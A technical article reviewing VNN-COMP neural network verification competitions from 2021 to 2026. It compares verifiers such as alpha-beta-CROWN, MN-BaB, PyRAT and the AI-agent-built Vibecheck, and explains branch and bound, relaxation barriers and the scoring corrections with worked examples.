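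The large gap on VGGNet16 probably has more to do with the network's size. It has 138 million parameters and 13.6 million neurons, more than a hundred times as many as any network in ETH's experiments. MN-BaB's parameters for tightening intervals take a lot of memory at that size. But the smaller GPU can't be the whole explanation, because VeriNet also proved only five instances. nnenum proved 11 on a machine with 256 gigabytes of main memory and no GPU, so GPU branch and bound was not necessary for many of these instances.

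Carvana UNet contains two networks that identify which pixels of a photograph belong to a car. One also has average pooling and a layer that enlarges the image. The times on individual instances suggest that MN-BaB may have failed on one of the networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved instances 0, 16 and 18 in less than eight seconds each, but MN-BaB solved none of them. MN-BaB did solve instances 1, 25 and 49 in less than 80 seconds each, though they took alpha-beta-CROWN longer, about 26 seconds each. If MN-BaB were only slower or less precise, it should have solved more of the instances that alpha-beta-CROWN solved quickly. Poor support for a particular layer, or too little memory for it, would explain the pattern better. auto_LiRPA let alpha-beta-CROWN support a wide range of architectures.

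The bias field benchmark tests whether smooth changes in brightness across an image can mislead a classifier. The VeriNet team proposed it and encoded each change with only 16 inputs. MN-BaB solved only 37 of the 72 instances, but it was the fastest tool on 17, so the network was not too large for it. VeriNet proved instances 1, 3 and 5 in less than six seconds each, while MN-BaB failed to solve them in five minutes. VeriNet also solved nearly every instance without PRIMA's constraints. An unsuitable mode or setting seems the most likely cause of MN-BaB's failures.

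Besides its usual neuron splits, MN-BaB could split the input box or encode the whole problem as a MILP, and it could use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The ETH team had to choose these modes by hand for each benchmark or type of network. Manual selection let MN-BaB handle very different problems, but a poor choice could affect a whole benchmark. Müller and colleagues list less tool tuning among their ideas for later competitions. In the competition report, the ETH team does not mention the protection against rounding errors that ERAN had.

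NN4Sys, a benchmark that the alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed with researchers at Northeastern University, uses networks that look up or count records in a database. These networks effectively have one to four inputs, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such problems require splitting inputs instead of neurons. PRIMA's constraints and ACS were therefore little help. On one series of increasingly large instances, MN-BaB's time rose to 105 seconds, on an instance that took alpha-beta-CROWN 51. MN-BaB solved none of the last 23 instances, which took alpha-beta-CROWN up to 207 seconds. MN-BaB showed a similar weakness on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs. It proved 110 instances there and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139, though that benchmark did not count towards the 2022 score.

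The alpha-beta-CROWN team also proposed the Large ResNets benchmark, with networks of up to 287,000 neurons. MN-BaB proved nine fewer instances on it than alpha-beta-CROWN, but found three counterexamples that alpha-beta-CROWN missed, each in less than two seconds.

The ETH team proposed the two SRI ResNet benchmarks, which come closest to the conditions for which it designed MN-BaB. Both use the same residual architecture with about 11,000 neurons, but the network in A was trained with weaker adversarial training than the one in B. Each benchmark has 72 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the team searched for the smallest change, up to 0.005, that would make the network misclassify it. It then set the perturbation radius to at most 70% of that change and allowed five minutes per instance.

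MN-BaB proved 45 instances across the two benchmarks, compared with 48 for alpha-beta-CROWN and 32 for VeriNet. On B, MN-BaB tied for the highest score despite proving one instance fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN, because it was the fastest tool on 24 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN on only nine. The constraints therefore made MN-BaB competitive on medium-sized residual networks, but alpha-beta-CROWN still proved more instances without needing CPLEX's cutting planes.

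## Who has challenged alpha-beta-CROWN since 2023?

ETH Zurich's MN-BaB came second in 2022, but the participant lists for 2023 to 2026 include no verifier from ETH, and none of the four competition reports gives a reason. Imperial College London's VeriNet, third in 2022, did not return either. Alpha-beta-CROWN has won every edition since. Its lead was very large at first, but in 2026 a verifier written with an AI coding agent came within 3% of its score.

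### The rankings and their corrections

The table gives the four highest overall scores in each edition. Scores from 2024 onward are for the regular track, and the 2024 scores include a later correction.

| Edition | Maximum | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | alpha-beta-CROWN 930.9 | Marabou 594.1 | PyRAT 585.5 | NeuralSAT 547.0 |
| 2024 | 1,200 | alpha-beta-CROWN 1,200.0 | NeuralSAT 1,113.1 | PyRAT 1,000.8 | Marabou 751.0 |
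| 2025 | 1,600 | alpha-beta-CROWN 1,566.9 | NeuralSAT 1,430.2 | PyRAT 1,228.4 | CORA 987.2 |
| 2026 | 2,400 | alpha-beta-CROWN 2,344.0 | Vibecheck 2,278.6 | PyRAT 1,813.6 | NeuralSAT 1,725.5 |

Marabou's second place in 2023 depends on a faulty result. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) credit Marabou with proving all 200 instances of a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image network, and alpha-beta-CROWN with proving 79. The alpha-beta-CROWN team then found that Marabou's answers on this benchmark were unsound. Marabou had passed the problems to the solver Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed when one should have. The published ranking still includes the 100 points Marabou received for the benchmark. Without them, Marabou would fall to fourth with 494.1 points, and alpha-beta-CROWN's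 score would rise to 991.4 because it would be the best remaining tool on that benchmark.

A scoring correction moved NeuralSAT from last place to second in VNN-COMP 2024. The main table of *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) gives it a score of 0. NeuralSAT had written its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the one the organisers expected, so the scoring program counted them as wrong answers. An appendix gives the corrected score of 1,113.1. CORA had the same problem, and its score rose from 251.7 to 439.5.

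Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) publish two rankings in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, because the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and narrowly fail to violate it on another. The table above uses the strict ranking. With a tolerance of one millionth, alpha-beta-CROWN's score rises to 1,600.0 and NeuralSAT's falls to 1,360.1, because 12 of NeuralSAT's proofs then conflict with an accepted counterexample. The top four places stay the same.

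Dividing the winner's lead by the number of benchmarks makes the years easier to compare. Alpha-beta-CROWN led the runner-up by an average of 34 points per benchmark in 2023, or 41 without Marabou's faulty result. The lead was 7 points in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 3 in 2026. The 2023 lead was probably so large partly because MN-BaB and VeriNet no longer competed. The later figures also depend on the choice of benchmarks, because a benchmark that several tools solve completely adds nothing to the lead.

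### GenBaB: splitting curved functions

Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers kept extending it during these years. Until 2023, its branch and bound split only ReLU neurons, for which zero is the natural place to split because they are linear on either side of it. A sine or sigmoid has no such point, so each part usually remains curved and still needs a relaxation. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) presents GenBaB, which can split a neuron's interval [l, u] at any point p.

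GenBaB chooses p so that the upper and lower lines in the two parts enclose as little area as possible. For the function z³ on the interval [0, 2], the tightest pair of lines without a split encloses an area of 6. Splitting in the middle, at p = 1, reduces the total to 1.5. Splitting at about 1.15 reduces it to 1.38, because the curve bends more sharply towards the right. Searching for the best point during verification would take too long, so GenBaB does it in advance for a grid of intervals and stores the results in a lookup table. This took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 746 seconds for a vision transformer, and the same table works for every instance on that network.

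GenBaB also has its own rule for choosing which neuron to split. To estimate the effect of a split, the older rule BaBSR carries the bound back only as far as the candidate neuron and ignores the remaining linear terms. GenBaB's rule keeps those terms and substitutes linear bounds on the neurons as functions of the network's inputs, which the verifier stored when it first bounded the network. This lets it skip all the layers in between.

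Shi and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-10 networks with four layers of 100 neurons. For each network, they used 100 images that CROWN could not verify and an attack could not break. The table shows how many images each version verified within 300 seconds.

| Version | Sigmoid | Sine | GeLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branching | 28 | 4 | 44 |
| Adapted BaBSR, split in the middle | 34 | 9 | 64 |
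| New rule, split in the middle | 57 | 56 | 74 |
| New rule, split points from the table | 58 | 60 | 82 |

On the sine network, the increase from 4 to 60 came almost entirely from choosing better neurons. The lookup table mattered more on the GeLU network, whose activation function is similar to ReLU but smooth.

GenBaB also supports operations with several inputs, such as the multiplications in transformers. On four vision transformers, it verified a total of 22 images without branching, 235 when it split only ReLU neurons, and 242 when it could also split other functions. Splitting other functions also added little on a power-grid benchmark, where the verifier checks whether a network's plan for running power plants obeys physical constraints. Of the 22 instances with no known counterexample, GenBaB verified 16 without branching, 21 with ReLU splits only, and all 22 with general splits.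 General splits are therefore most useful in networks that have no ReLU neurons.

ETH's earlier verifier PRIMA had been strong on sigmoid and tanh networks. GenBaB verified more images than PRIMA on each of eight MNIST networks, using the same settings as ETH's tests. On a convolutional tanh network, GenBaB verified 75 images and PRIMA verified 30. Alpha-beta-CROWN verified 69 images on that network without branching, so most of the improvement there came from its optimised bounds.

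### BICCOS: cutting planes from finished branches

GCP-CROWN took its cutting planes from a MILP solver, which may not find any before the time limit on a large network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cutting planes from branch and bound instead.

Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Let a be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, as in the MILP encoding. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy

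a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, this can exclude real inputs. But it excludes only inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property, so adding it elsewhere can't hide a counterexample.

The original inequality does not help the search that produced it, because every other case in that search already has neuron 1 or neuron 3 fixed as active and so satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the inequality by scoring how much each neuron contributed to the proof and testing whether fewer neurons are enough. If the proof still works with only neuron 3 fixed as inactive, the inequality becomes a₃ ≥ 1. Neuron 3 must then be active in every open case, so the verifier never has to split it.

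BICCOS also builds many shallow search trees before the main search begins. The trees split different neurons, so an inequality from one tree can tighten the bounds in another. All cases can share one list of inequalities, even though each case has fixed different neurons. GCP-CROWN's original bounds did not allow for inequalities that contain fixed variables, so Zhou and colleagues added multipliers to handle them. Without these multipliers, the verifier would have to rewrite the list for every case.

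BICCOS's main practical contribution is making cutting planes work on larger networks. Zhou and colleagues report that it can find hundreds of useful cutting planes during a search, and that it improved results on cifar100 and tinyimagenet, two benchmarks whose networks are too large for GCP-CROWN's MILP solver. In the 2024 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 248 instances on these two benchmarks, NeuralSAT 184 and PyRAT 115. These totals are for whole verifiers, so they do not show how many of alpha-beta-CROWN's extra proofs came from BICCOS.

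### Clip-and-Verify: shrinking the input box

Linear bound propagation gives a single number and also a linear bound that depends on the input. This linear bound may already prove the property in part of the input box, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes how alpha-beta-CROWN uses it to discard that part.

In the earlier two-neuron example, the property is h₁ + h₂ < 2.5, but the linear bound x₁ + 2 reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, so the proof fails. Wherever x₁ is below 0.5, however, the bound is below 2.5 and the property holds. The verifier can therefore clip the box to 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. The inputs of both neurons now range only over [−0.5, 2], and redrawing the upper lines gives

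h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This completes the proof without any branching, whereas splitting the input box took three boxes.

Neuron splits can clip the box too. If a neuron receives x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and neither input can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.5 when the neuron is active. The new box has a sixteenth of the original area. *Clip-and-Verify* also uses such constraints to tighten neurons' intervals directly, and it does all this on the GPU without an external solver.

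Clipping was new in the 2025 entry. The alpha-beta-CROWN team gives one example of its effect in Kaulen and colleagues' report. Clipping more than halved both the problem size and the total running time for networks that serve as Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles into a stable state. The team describes no new technique for 2026.

### Marabou and NeuralSAT: constraints and logic

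Marabou, from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Stanford University and the company NRI Secure, treats verification as a constraint satisfaction problem. It combines bounds in the style of ETH's DeepPoly with a specialised convex optimiser, and it splits the search across CPU cores. The organisers ran it without a GPU. It supports many types of network, which helped it enter nine of the ten scored benchmarks in 2023. It did not compete in 2025 or 2026.

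NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen at George Mason University, adapts *conflict-driven clause learning*, the method modern SAT solvers use to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a condition, called a clause, that rules out the same combination later. In NeuralSAT, the choices are the signs of neurons, and a separate component uses a relaxation to check whether a violation is still possible.

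NeuralSAT had clause learning in 2023, a year before the closely related BICCOS became part of alpha-beta-CROWN. If no violation is possible when neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, the learned clause requires at least one of them to be active. BICCOS expresses the same condition as the inequality a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1, which can also tighten a relaxation by excluding fractional values such as a₁ = a₃ = 0.4.

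NeuralSAT's developers state that it runs on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks without parameter tuning. This makes its second places in 2024 and 2025 more impressive, since many teams choose settings for each benchmark. In 2026 it finished 88 points behind PyRAT. It proved more instances than PyRAT, 1,639 to 1,586, but found fewer counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and none for PyRAT.

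### PyRAT and CORA: zonotopes

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, represents the possible values of neurons as *zonotopes*. In a zonotope, every value is a constant plus multiples of shared terms that each range over [−1, 1]. For the two-neuron network, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so the neurons receive

z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂.

An unstable ReLU neuron adds a new term to account for the uncertainty in its output. With both inputs in [−2, 2], a standard relaxation gives

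h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2 and h₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₄/2.

Adding them cancels e₂ and leaves e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2, which is at most 3. CROWN and DeepPoly found the same bound. Zonotopes reach it by working forwards through the network, while CROWN substitutes backwards from the output. But using a single new term forces the zonotope's upper and lower lines to be parallel. Here the lower line is z/2, which allows an output of −1 that no ReLU can produce. Backward linear bounds allow a separate lower slope, which alpha-CROWN can optimise.

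PyRAT makes up for loose bounds by splitting, and on small networks it splits the input box. In 2023 its developers described no neuron splits for larger networks, but by 2025 PyRAT could split ReLU neurons and use a GPU to process the splits. It ran on the competition's CPU machine until 2025 and on a GPU machine in 2026. Like ERAN, PyRAT protects its bounds against rounding errors, but only when running on a CPU. It finished third in every edition from 2023 to 2026, counting the 2024 correction.

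CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, is a MATLAB program that also analyses control systems containing neural networks. In 2024 it mainly used polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets. For the 2025 competition its developers used ordinary zonotopes, processed many cases together on a GPU, and split inputs and neurons at the same time. They also added a procedure that repeatedly narrows the input set around the inputs that might violate the property. Clip-and-Verify has the same aim. CORA scored 37% of the maximum in 2024, 62% in 2025, and 44% in 2026, when it took part in only 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

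### Vibecheck: a verifier written with an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a developer describes what a program should do and an AI model writes the code.

Ladner and colleagues' report lists Vibecheck's components as bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving, alpha-CROWN-style slope optimisation, and a GPU solver for branch and bound. Star sets, which describe possible values with linear constraints, are also the basis of nnenum, Bak's earlier verifier. The developers call the branch-and-bound solver "maybe new". The other components are established techniques, so Vibecheck's main achievement is combining them in a fast program that works on many types of network.

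In the regular track, Vibecheck solved 3,108 of 3,373 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164, a difference of 35 proofs and 21 counterexamples. Vibecheck was also second in the smaller extended track, with 574.0 points to alpha-beta-CROWN's 600.0. It supported every benchmark, something alpha-beta-CROWN's developers achieved through years of work on auto_LiRPA and its extensions. Another verifier from Vibecheck's research group, nnenum, runs on a CPU and scored 489.3 after entering about half of the regular benchmarks.

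This is strong evidence that an expert team with an AI agent can now build a leading verifier in months. It does not show what a team without that expertise could do. Bak has worked on neural network verification since before the first VNN-COMP and helped write several of the competition's reports, including the one for 2026. The techniques were public, and the developers had many public problems to test on. Fifteen of the 24 regular benchmarks have a year between 2022 and 2024 in their names.

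Errors are a particular concern in a verifier whose code an AI model wrote, because a small mistake can produce false proofs. Vibecheck had no incorrect results in the regular track, while alpha-beta-CROWN had one. This is encouraging, but the organisers cannot check proofs directly, so some mistakes may have gone undetected.

### How similar have the leading verifiers become?

Kaulen and colleagues conclude, as the two previous reports did, that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. Consistent with this, the share of tools using a GPU machine rose from two of seven in 2023 to four of eight in 2024, four of seven in 2025 and ten of 13 in 2026.

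The tools have converged more in how they search than in how they compute bounds. All of the top four in 2026 divide hard problems into cases and use a GPU, but PyRAT still relies on zonotopes, Vibecheck uses several kinds of bound, and NeuralSAT organises its search around learned clauses. Some ideas from different traditions now serve similar purposes, for example clause learning and BICCOS, or CORA's input refinement and Clip-and-Verify.

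Some entrants build directly on alpha-beta-CROWN's methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier from RWTH Aachen University, runs CROWN and alpha-CROWN through the auto_LiRPA library. Bright, from the University of Kent, implements its own GPU bound propagation, based partly on the alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN papers. It finished seventh in 2026. Vibecheck adopts alpha-CROWN's idea of optimising slopes, though its developers do not mention using auto_LiRPA.

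Other teams' verifiers have also continued to use ETH's methods without an ETH entry. Marabou used DeepPoly-style bounds, and nnenum's developers added similar ones in 2023. None of the four leading teams in 2026 lists PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints among its techniques. Alpha-beta-CROWN still bounds neurons jointly, but with inequalities from MILP solvers and its own search.

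## What do the results show about complete and incomplete verification?

ETH's verifiers fell behind alpha-beta-CROWN in proofs, while finding just as many counterexamples. The totals come from the reports by Bak and colleagues for 2021 and Müller and colleagues for 2022:

| Year | Verifier | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ERAN | 177 | 479 |
| 2021 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 177 | 589 |
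| 2022 | MN-BaB | 227 | 585 |
| 2022 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 227 | 723 |

The 2021 figures include an unscored benchmark of CIFAR-10 networks, so they are higher than the totals for the eight scored benchmarks.

MN-BaB is complete on ReLU networks, and so is ERAN when it encodes the whole network as a mixed-integer program, so this table doesn't show that complete verification beats incomplete verification. Measuring how much completeness matters requires comparing verifiers that branch with verifiers that don't, preferably on the same networks.

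### Why the counterexample totals were equal

A counterexample is a single input, and a gradient attack often finds one in seconds if it exists. Even randgen, a baseline in the 2021 results that tries random inputs, found 28 of the 47 known counterexamples on the collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu. Every leading verifier runs an attack first, so they all find the easy counterexamples. A proof has to cover every input in the set, so it depends on the verifier's bounds.

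The choice of instances also hides differences. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed the cifar10_resnet benchmark in 2021 and dropped every image on which its attack succeeded. No tool found a counterexample on that benchmark, though some of the unsolved instances may still have one.

On two benchmarks from 2026 where attacks work badly, the verifiers found very different numbers of counterexamples. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its proposers hid from standard attacks. According to Ladner and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 of them, the AI-written verifier Vibecheck 39 and the French verifier PyRAT seven. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks with a sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1. The function is flat except for one jump, so its gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. On this benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT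 one, and no tool proved that any property held. Equal totals in 2021 and 2022 therefore reflect the instances more than the verifiers' ability to search.

### Complete verifiers also run out of time

A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every property only if it has unlimited time. RPM, a verifier from Stanford that took part in 2021, computes exact sets of inputs and outputs, so it has no relaxation error. On ACAS Xu it proved 28 properties within the limit of 116 seconds, while ERAN proved 125 and alpha-beta-CROWN 138. RPM had no parallel implementation, which made it even slower, but the comparison shows that an exact method is of little use if it can't finish in time.

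In a competition, it matters more whether a verifier can use extra time to tighten its bound. Plain CROWN computes one bound and stops, so another hour would not change the result. Branch and bound can use the extra time, as in the two-neuron example, where two cuts of the input box lowered the bound from 3 to 8/3 and then to 2.4.

If the time limit had expired after the first cut, the verifier would have had a sound bound of 8/3 but no proof. Wang and colleagues use such bounds when they stop Beta-CROWN early and treat it as an incomplete verifier, so the same program can be complete or incomplete depending on how long it runs. The two labels are useful for describing what a method can do in principle, but most of the verification in the competition falls between them.

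### SuperSimple, a verifier without branching

SuperSimple served as a rough control in the 2026 competition because it runs an attack, CROWN and alpha-CROWN in turn but never branches. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to find out which benchmarks had become too easy.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and proved 1,982 properties. Some of the gap comes from benchmarks on which SuperSimple solved nothing, perhaps because it didn't support an operation or the networks were too large for its machine. Ladner and colleagues list results for SuperSimple on 16 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 16, alpha-beta-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and proved 1,607 properties, so SuperSimple found 93% as many counterexamples but only 34% as many proofs. Two synthetic benchmarks built to test verifiers,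 SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, account for 61 of the 80 counterexamples by which SuperSimple trailed.

The proofs vary enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| malbeware (malware classifiers) | 120 | 121 |
| cora (image classifiers) | 21 | 25 |
| dist_shift (sheared digits) | 53 | 64 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
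| relusplitter (networks rewritten to be harder) | 28 | 96 |
| nn4sys (database and video-streaming networks) | 26 | 194 |
| cifar100 (image classifiers) | 0 | 127 |
| tinyimagenet (image classifiers) | 0 | 139 |

Branching was almost unnecessary on malbeware, where SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances, one more than Vibecheck. SuperSimple proved over 80% as many properties as alpha-beta-CROWN on cora and dist_shift, but fewer than half as many on the other benchmarks in the table.

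The two zeros exaggerate the difference. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, which put CROWN-based tools at a disadvantage. Alpha-CROWN could still have proved some of the remaining images, but SuperSimple may have run out of time, since it ran without a GPU and had 100 seconds per instance for networks with at least 17 convolutional layers.

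Hardware is a much less likely explanation on ACAS Xu and safeNLP. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and a safeNLP network has 128, and CROWN's matrix products for networks of this size take very little time on any modern processor. A faster machine would therefore probably have made no difference on these two benchmarks, which account for 342 of SuperSimple's 1,063 missing proofs, or about a third.

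The relusplitter benchmark is interesting for another reason. Its proposers took instances from earlier competitions and rewrote the networks so that they had more unstable neurons but computed the same function. To see how this is possible, take a neuron whose input z always lies in [0, 2]. It is stable and outputs exactly z. But one can also write

z = 1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z),

and now both ReLUs are unstable. At z = 1 the true value is 1, but the usual relaxation of the two neurons allows anything from 0.5 to 1.5. An incomplete verifier may prove the property for the original network and fail on the rewritten one, even though the two networks always give the same output. A complete verifier would eventually return the same answer for both. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 120 instances, some original and some rewritten.

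### Adding branching on the same networks

SuperSimple and alpha-beta-CROWN differ in more than branching, since alpha-beta-CROWN also uses cutting planes, a mixed-integer solver and a GPU. Comparing one verifier with and without branching is a better test of branching's effect. In the tests described earlier, branching more than quadrupled the number of proofs Wang and colleagues obtained on a small MNIST network. With branching, MN-BaB completed 16 more proofs on one residual network but only six more on another.

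Wang and colleagues also report results for plain CROWN on ETH's networks, using the same 1,000 images for each method. I calculated the last column, which is the share of the gap between CROWN and the upper limit that branch and bound closed.

| Network | CROWN | Beta-CROWN, stopped early | Upper limit | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8×100 | 18.2% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 69% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 29.2% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 79% |
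| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 99% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 71.1% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 35.9% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 42.1% | 51.6% | 55.0% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 100% |

CROWN ran on a CPU here and Beta-CROWN on a GPU. This affects the running times but not CROWN's percentages, because CROWN computes the same bound on either. The comparison is less direct for the two fully connected networks at the top of the table, because Beta-CROWN also used mixed-integer programs on them.

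On the ResNet, CROWN proves robustness for 24.1% of the images in about a second each, and attacks succeed on all but 24.8%, so only 0.7% remain undecided. Training the network for provable robustness made this possible, but the network is robust on only about a quarter of the images. On MNIST ConvSmall, CROWN misses more than three quarters of the images that Beta-CROWN can prove, so a user with only CROWN would badly underestimate the network's robustness.

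Semidefinite programming is another way to try to close the gap. It gives a much tighter relaxation than linear bounds because it also constrains the products of pairs of neuron values. Wang and colleagues compared Beta-CROWN with SDP-FO, a verifier of this kind, on seven adversarially trained networks, and Beta-CROWN verified more images on all seven. On the small MNIST network, SDP-FO verified 43.4% of the images and took more than 20 hours per image, whereas Beta-CROWN verified 70.5% and took 21 seconds on average. SDP-FO's figures come from its developers' paper, because rerunning it on 200 images would have taken about 5,400 GPU hours for one network.

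### How the perturbation radius changes the picture

The cifar10_resnet benchmark from 2021 shows how quickly plain bounds break down. Before the competition, the alpha-beta-CROWN team tested both of its networks with an attack and with CROWN:

| Network | Radius | Correct without changes | Survives the attack | CROWN proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 1/255 | 69.25% | 62.24% | 57.16% |
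| ResNet-2B | 2/255 | 69.25% | 54.82% | 26.88% |
| ResNet-4B | 1/255 | 77.20% | 69.75% | 23.28% |
| ResNet-4B | 2/255 | 77.20% | 61.41% | 0.24% |

ResNet-2B has 6,244 ReLU neurons and ResNet-4B has 14,436. At a radius of 1/255, CROWN proves robustness for 92% of the images on which the attack fails on ResNet-2B, but only a third on ResNet-4B. Doubling the radius reduces these shares to 49% and 0.4%. The attack results change far less, so most of the drop must come from looser bounds, unless the larger radius creates many counterexamples that the attack misses.

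Both effects are expected from the relaxation. A larger radius widens each neuron's input interval, which makes more neurons unstable and enlarges their triangles. In a deeper network, the slack from each layer widens the intervals in later ones.

The competition used 48 images with a radius of 2/255 for ResNet-2B and 24 with a radius of 1/255 for ResNet-4B. The team drew them at random from the correctly classified images that survived the attack. If CROWN did as well on this sample as on the test set, it would have proved about 24 images on the first network and eight on the second, or 32 in total. ERAN proved 43 of the 72 images and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 58. By this estimate, ERAN's tighter relaxations added about 11 proofs to CROWN's total, and alpha-beta-CROWN's optimised slopes and branching added about 26.

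### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

An incomplete verifier cannot remove any more impossible points from the triangle around an unstable ReLU neuron's graph by choosing better lines in z and h, because the triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* puts the LP-based relaxations known in 2019 into one framework and measures how well the best possible relaxation in it would perform. Computing that optimum for ReLU networks took more than 22 CPU-years of experiments. The results suggest an "inherent barrier" to tight verification for the whole class, which includes CROWN, DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN. Alpha-CROWN's tighter intervals do not remove the barrier, because an LP verifier that tightened its intervals in the same way would face the same limit.

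This barrier appears in the SafeNLP results. The benchmark's networks have a single hidden layer, so each neuron's input is a linear function of the network's inputs and CROWN's intervals are exact. Alpha-CROWN can therefore improve only the slopes, and with the best slopes its bound equals that of the LP with triangles. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 1,080 instances and found 418 of the properties to be true. SuperSimple proved 161 of them, or 39%. N2v, a verifier from Vanderbilt University that can relax networks with star sets and an LP solver, also proved exactly 161. This could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if both tools had reached the limit of the triangle relaxation.

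*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The trick is to relate a neuron's output to all the separate inputs of its weighted sum, rather than to the sum z alone. In the two-neuron example,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1, we have h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂. In the same way, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives

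h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2,

which is the exact maximum. The triangles gave 3. They can't express the inequality h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, because they don't distinguish between different inputs with the same sum. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, for instance, the first neuron receives z₁ = 0 and outputs 0, but its triangle allows any output up to 1. In experiments on ETH's networks, a fast propagation algorithm with the new relaxation proved more than the strongest possible method restricted to triangles.

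ERAN's answer to the barrier was PRIMA, which bounds several neurons in a layer jointly. This too has a limit, as long as the verifier relaxes one layer at a time. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1]. Its first layer computes h = ReLU(x), and its output is

y = ReLU(1/2 − h) + ReLU(x − 1/4).

Suppose the property is y > 0.2. It is true, because the minimum of y is 1/4. For y to be zero, x would have to be at least 1/2, so that h is at least 1/2, and also at most 1/4, which is impossible.

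The first layer has only one neuron, so the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of the layer. At x = 0, it allows h = 1/2, which makes both terms of y zero. The verifier therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, even if it handles the second layer exactly, so grouping more neurons within a layer would not help.

A single split does. If x is negative, h is 0 and y is at least 1/2. Otherwise h equals x, and since ReLU(z) is never less than z,

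y ≥ (1/2 − x) + (x − 1/4) = 1/4.

Cutting planes that involve several layers, like most of GCP-CROWN's, could also exclude the impossible point. But the verifier has to find them first, whereas it can always split another neuron. I think this best explains why ETH's strong relaxations did not make up for ERAN's lack of fast branching, and why they became more useful once MN-BaB combined them with fast branching.

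### Smooth activation functions

Branch and bound is complete on ReLU networks because enough splits make the relaxation exact. A sigmoid stays curved after every split, so its relaxation never becomes exact. Halving a short interval reduces the largest gap between the curve and a straight line through its endpoints to about a quarter of its size. If a property holds with some margin, finer splits can eventually prove it, but there is no fixed limit on the number of cases required, and smaller margins require more.

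In practice, incomplete bounds can still do well on such networks. The ERAN team's 2021 benchmark had 36 instances for a ReLU network and 36 for a sigmoid network, and neither ERAN nor alpha-beta-CROWN was complete on the sigmoid instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 60 of the 72 instances, so it must have proved at least 24 of the sigmoid ones. At the time it could split only ReLU neurons, so it could not use branching on the sigmoid network. ERAN proved 46 instances, at least ten of them for the sigmoid network.

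Branching can still help in practice when verification is not strictly complete. GenBaB later introduced branching on smooth functions, which roughly doubled the number of proofs in its developers' sigmoid test. The competition's power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, mixes ReLU with sigmoid, sine, cosine and quadratic functions. In 2026, SuperSimple proved 17 of its 69 instances and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 62.

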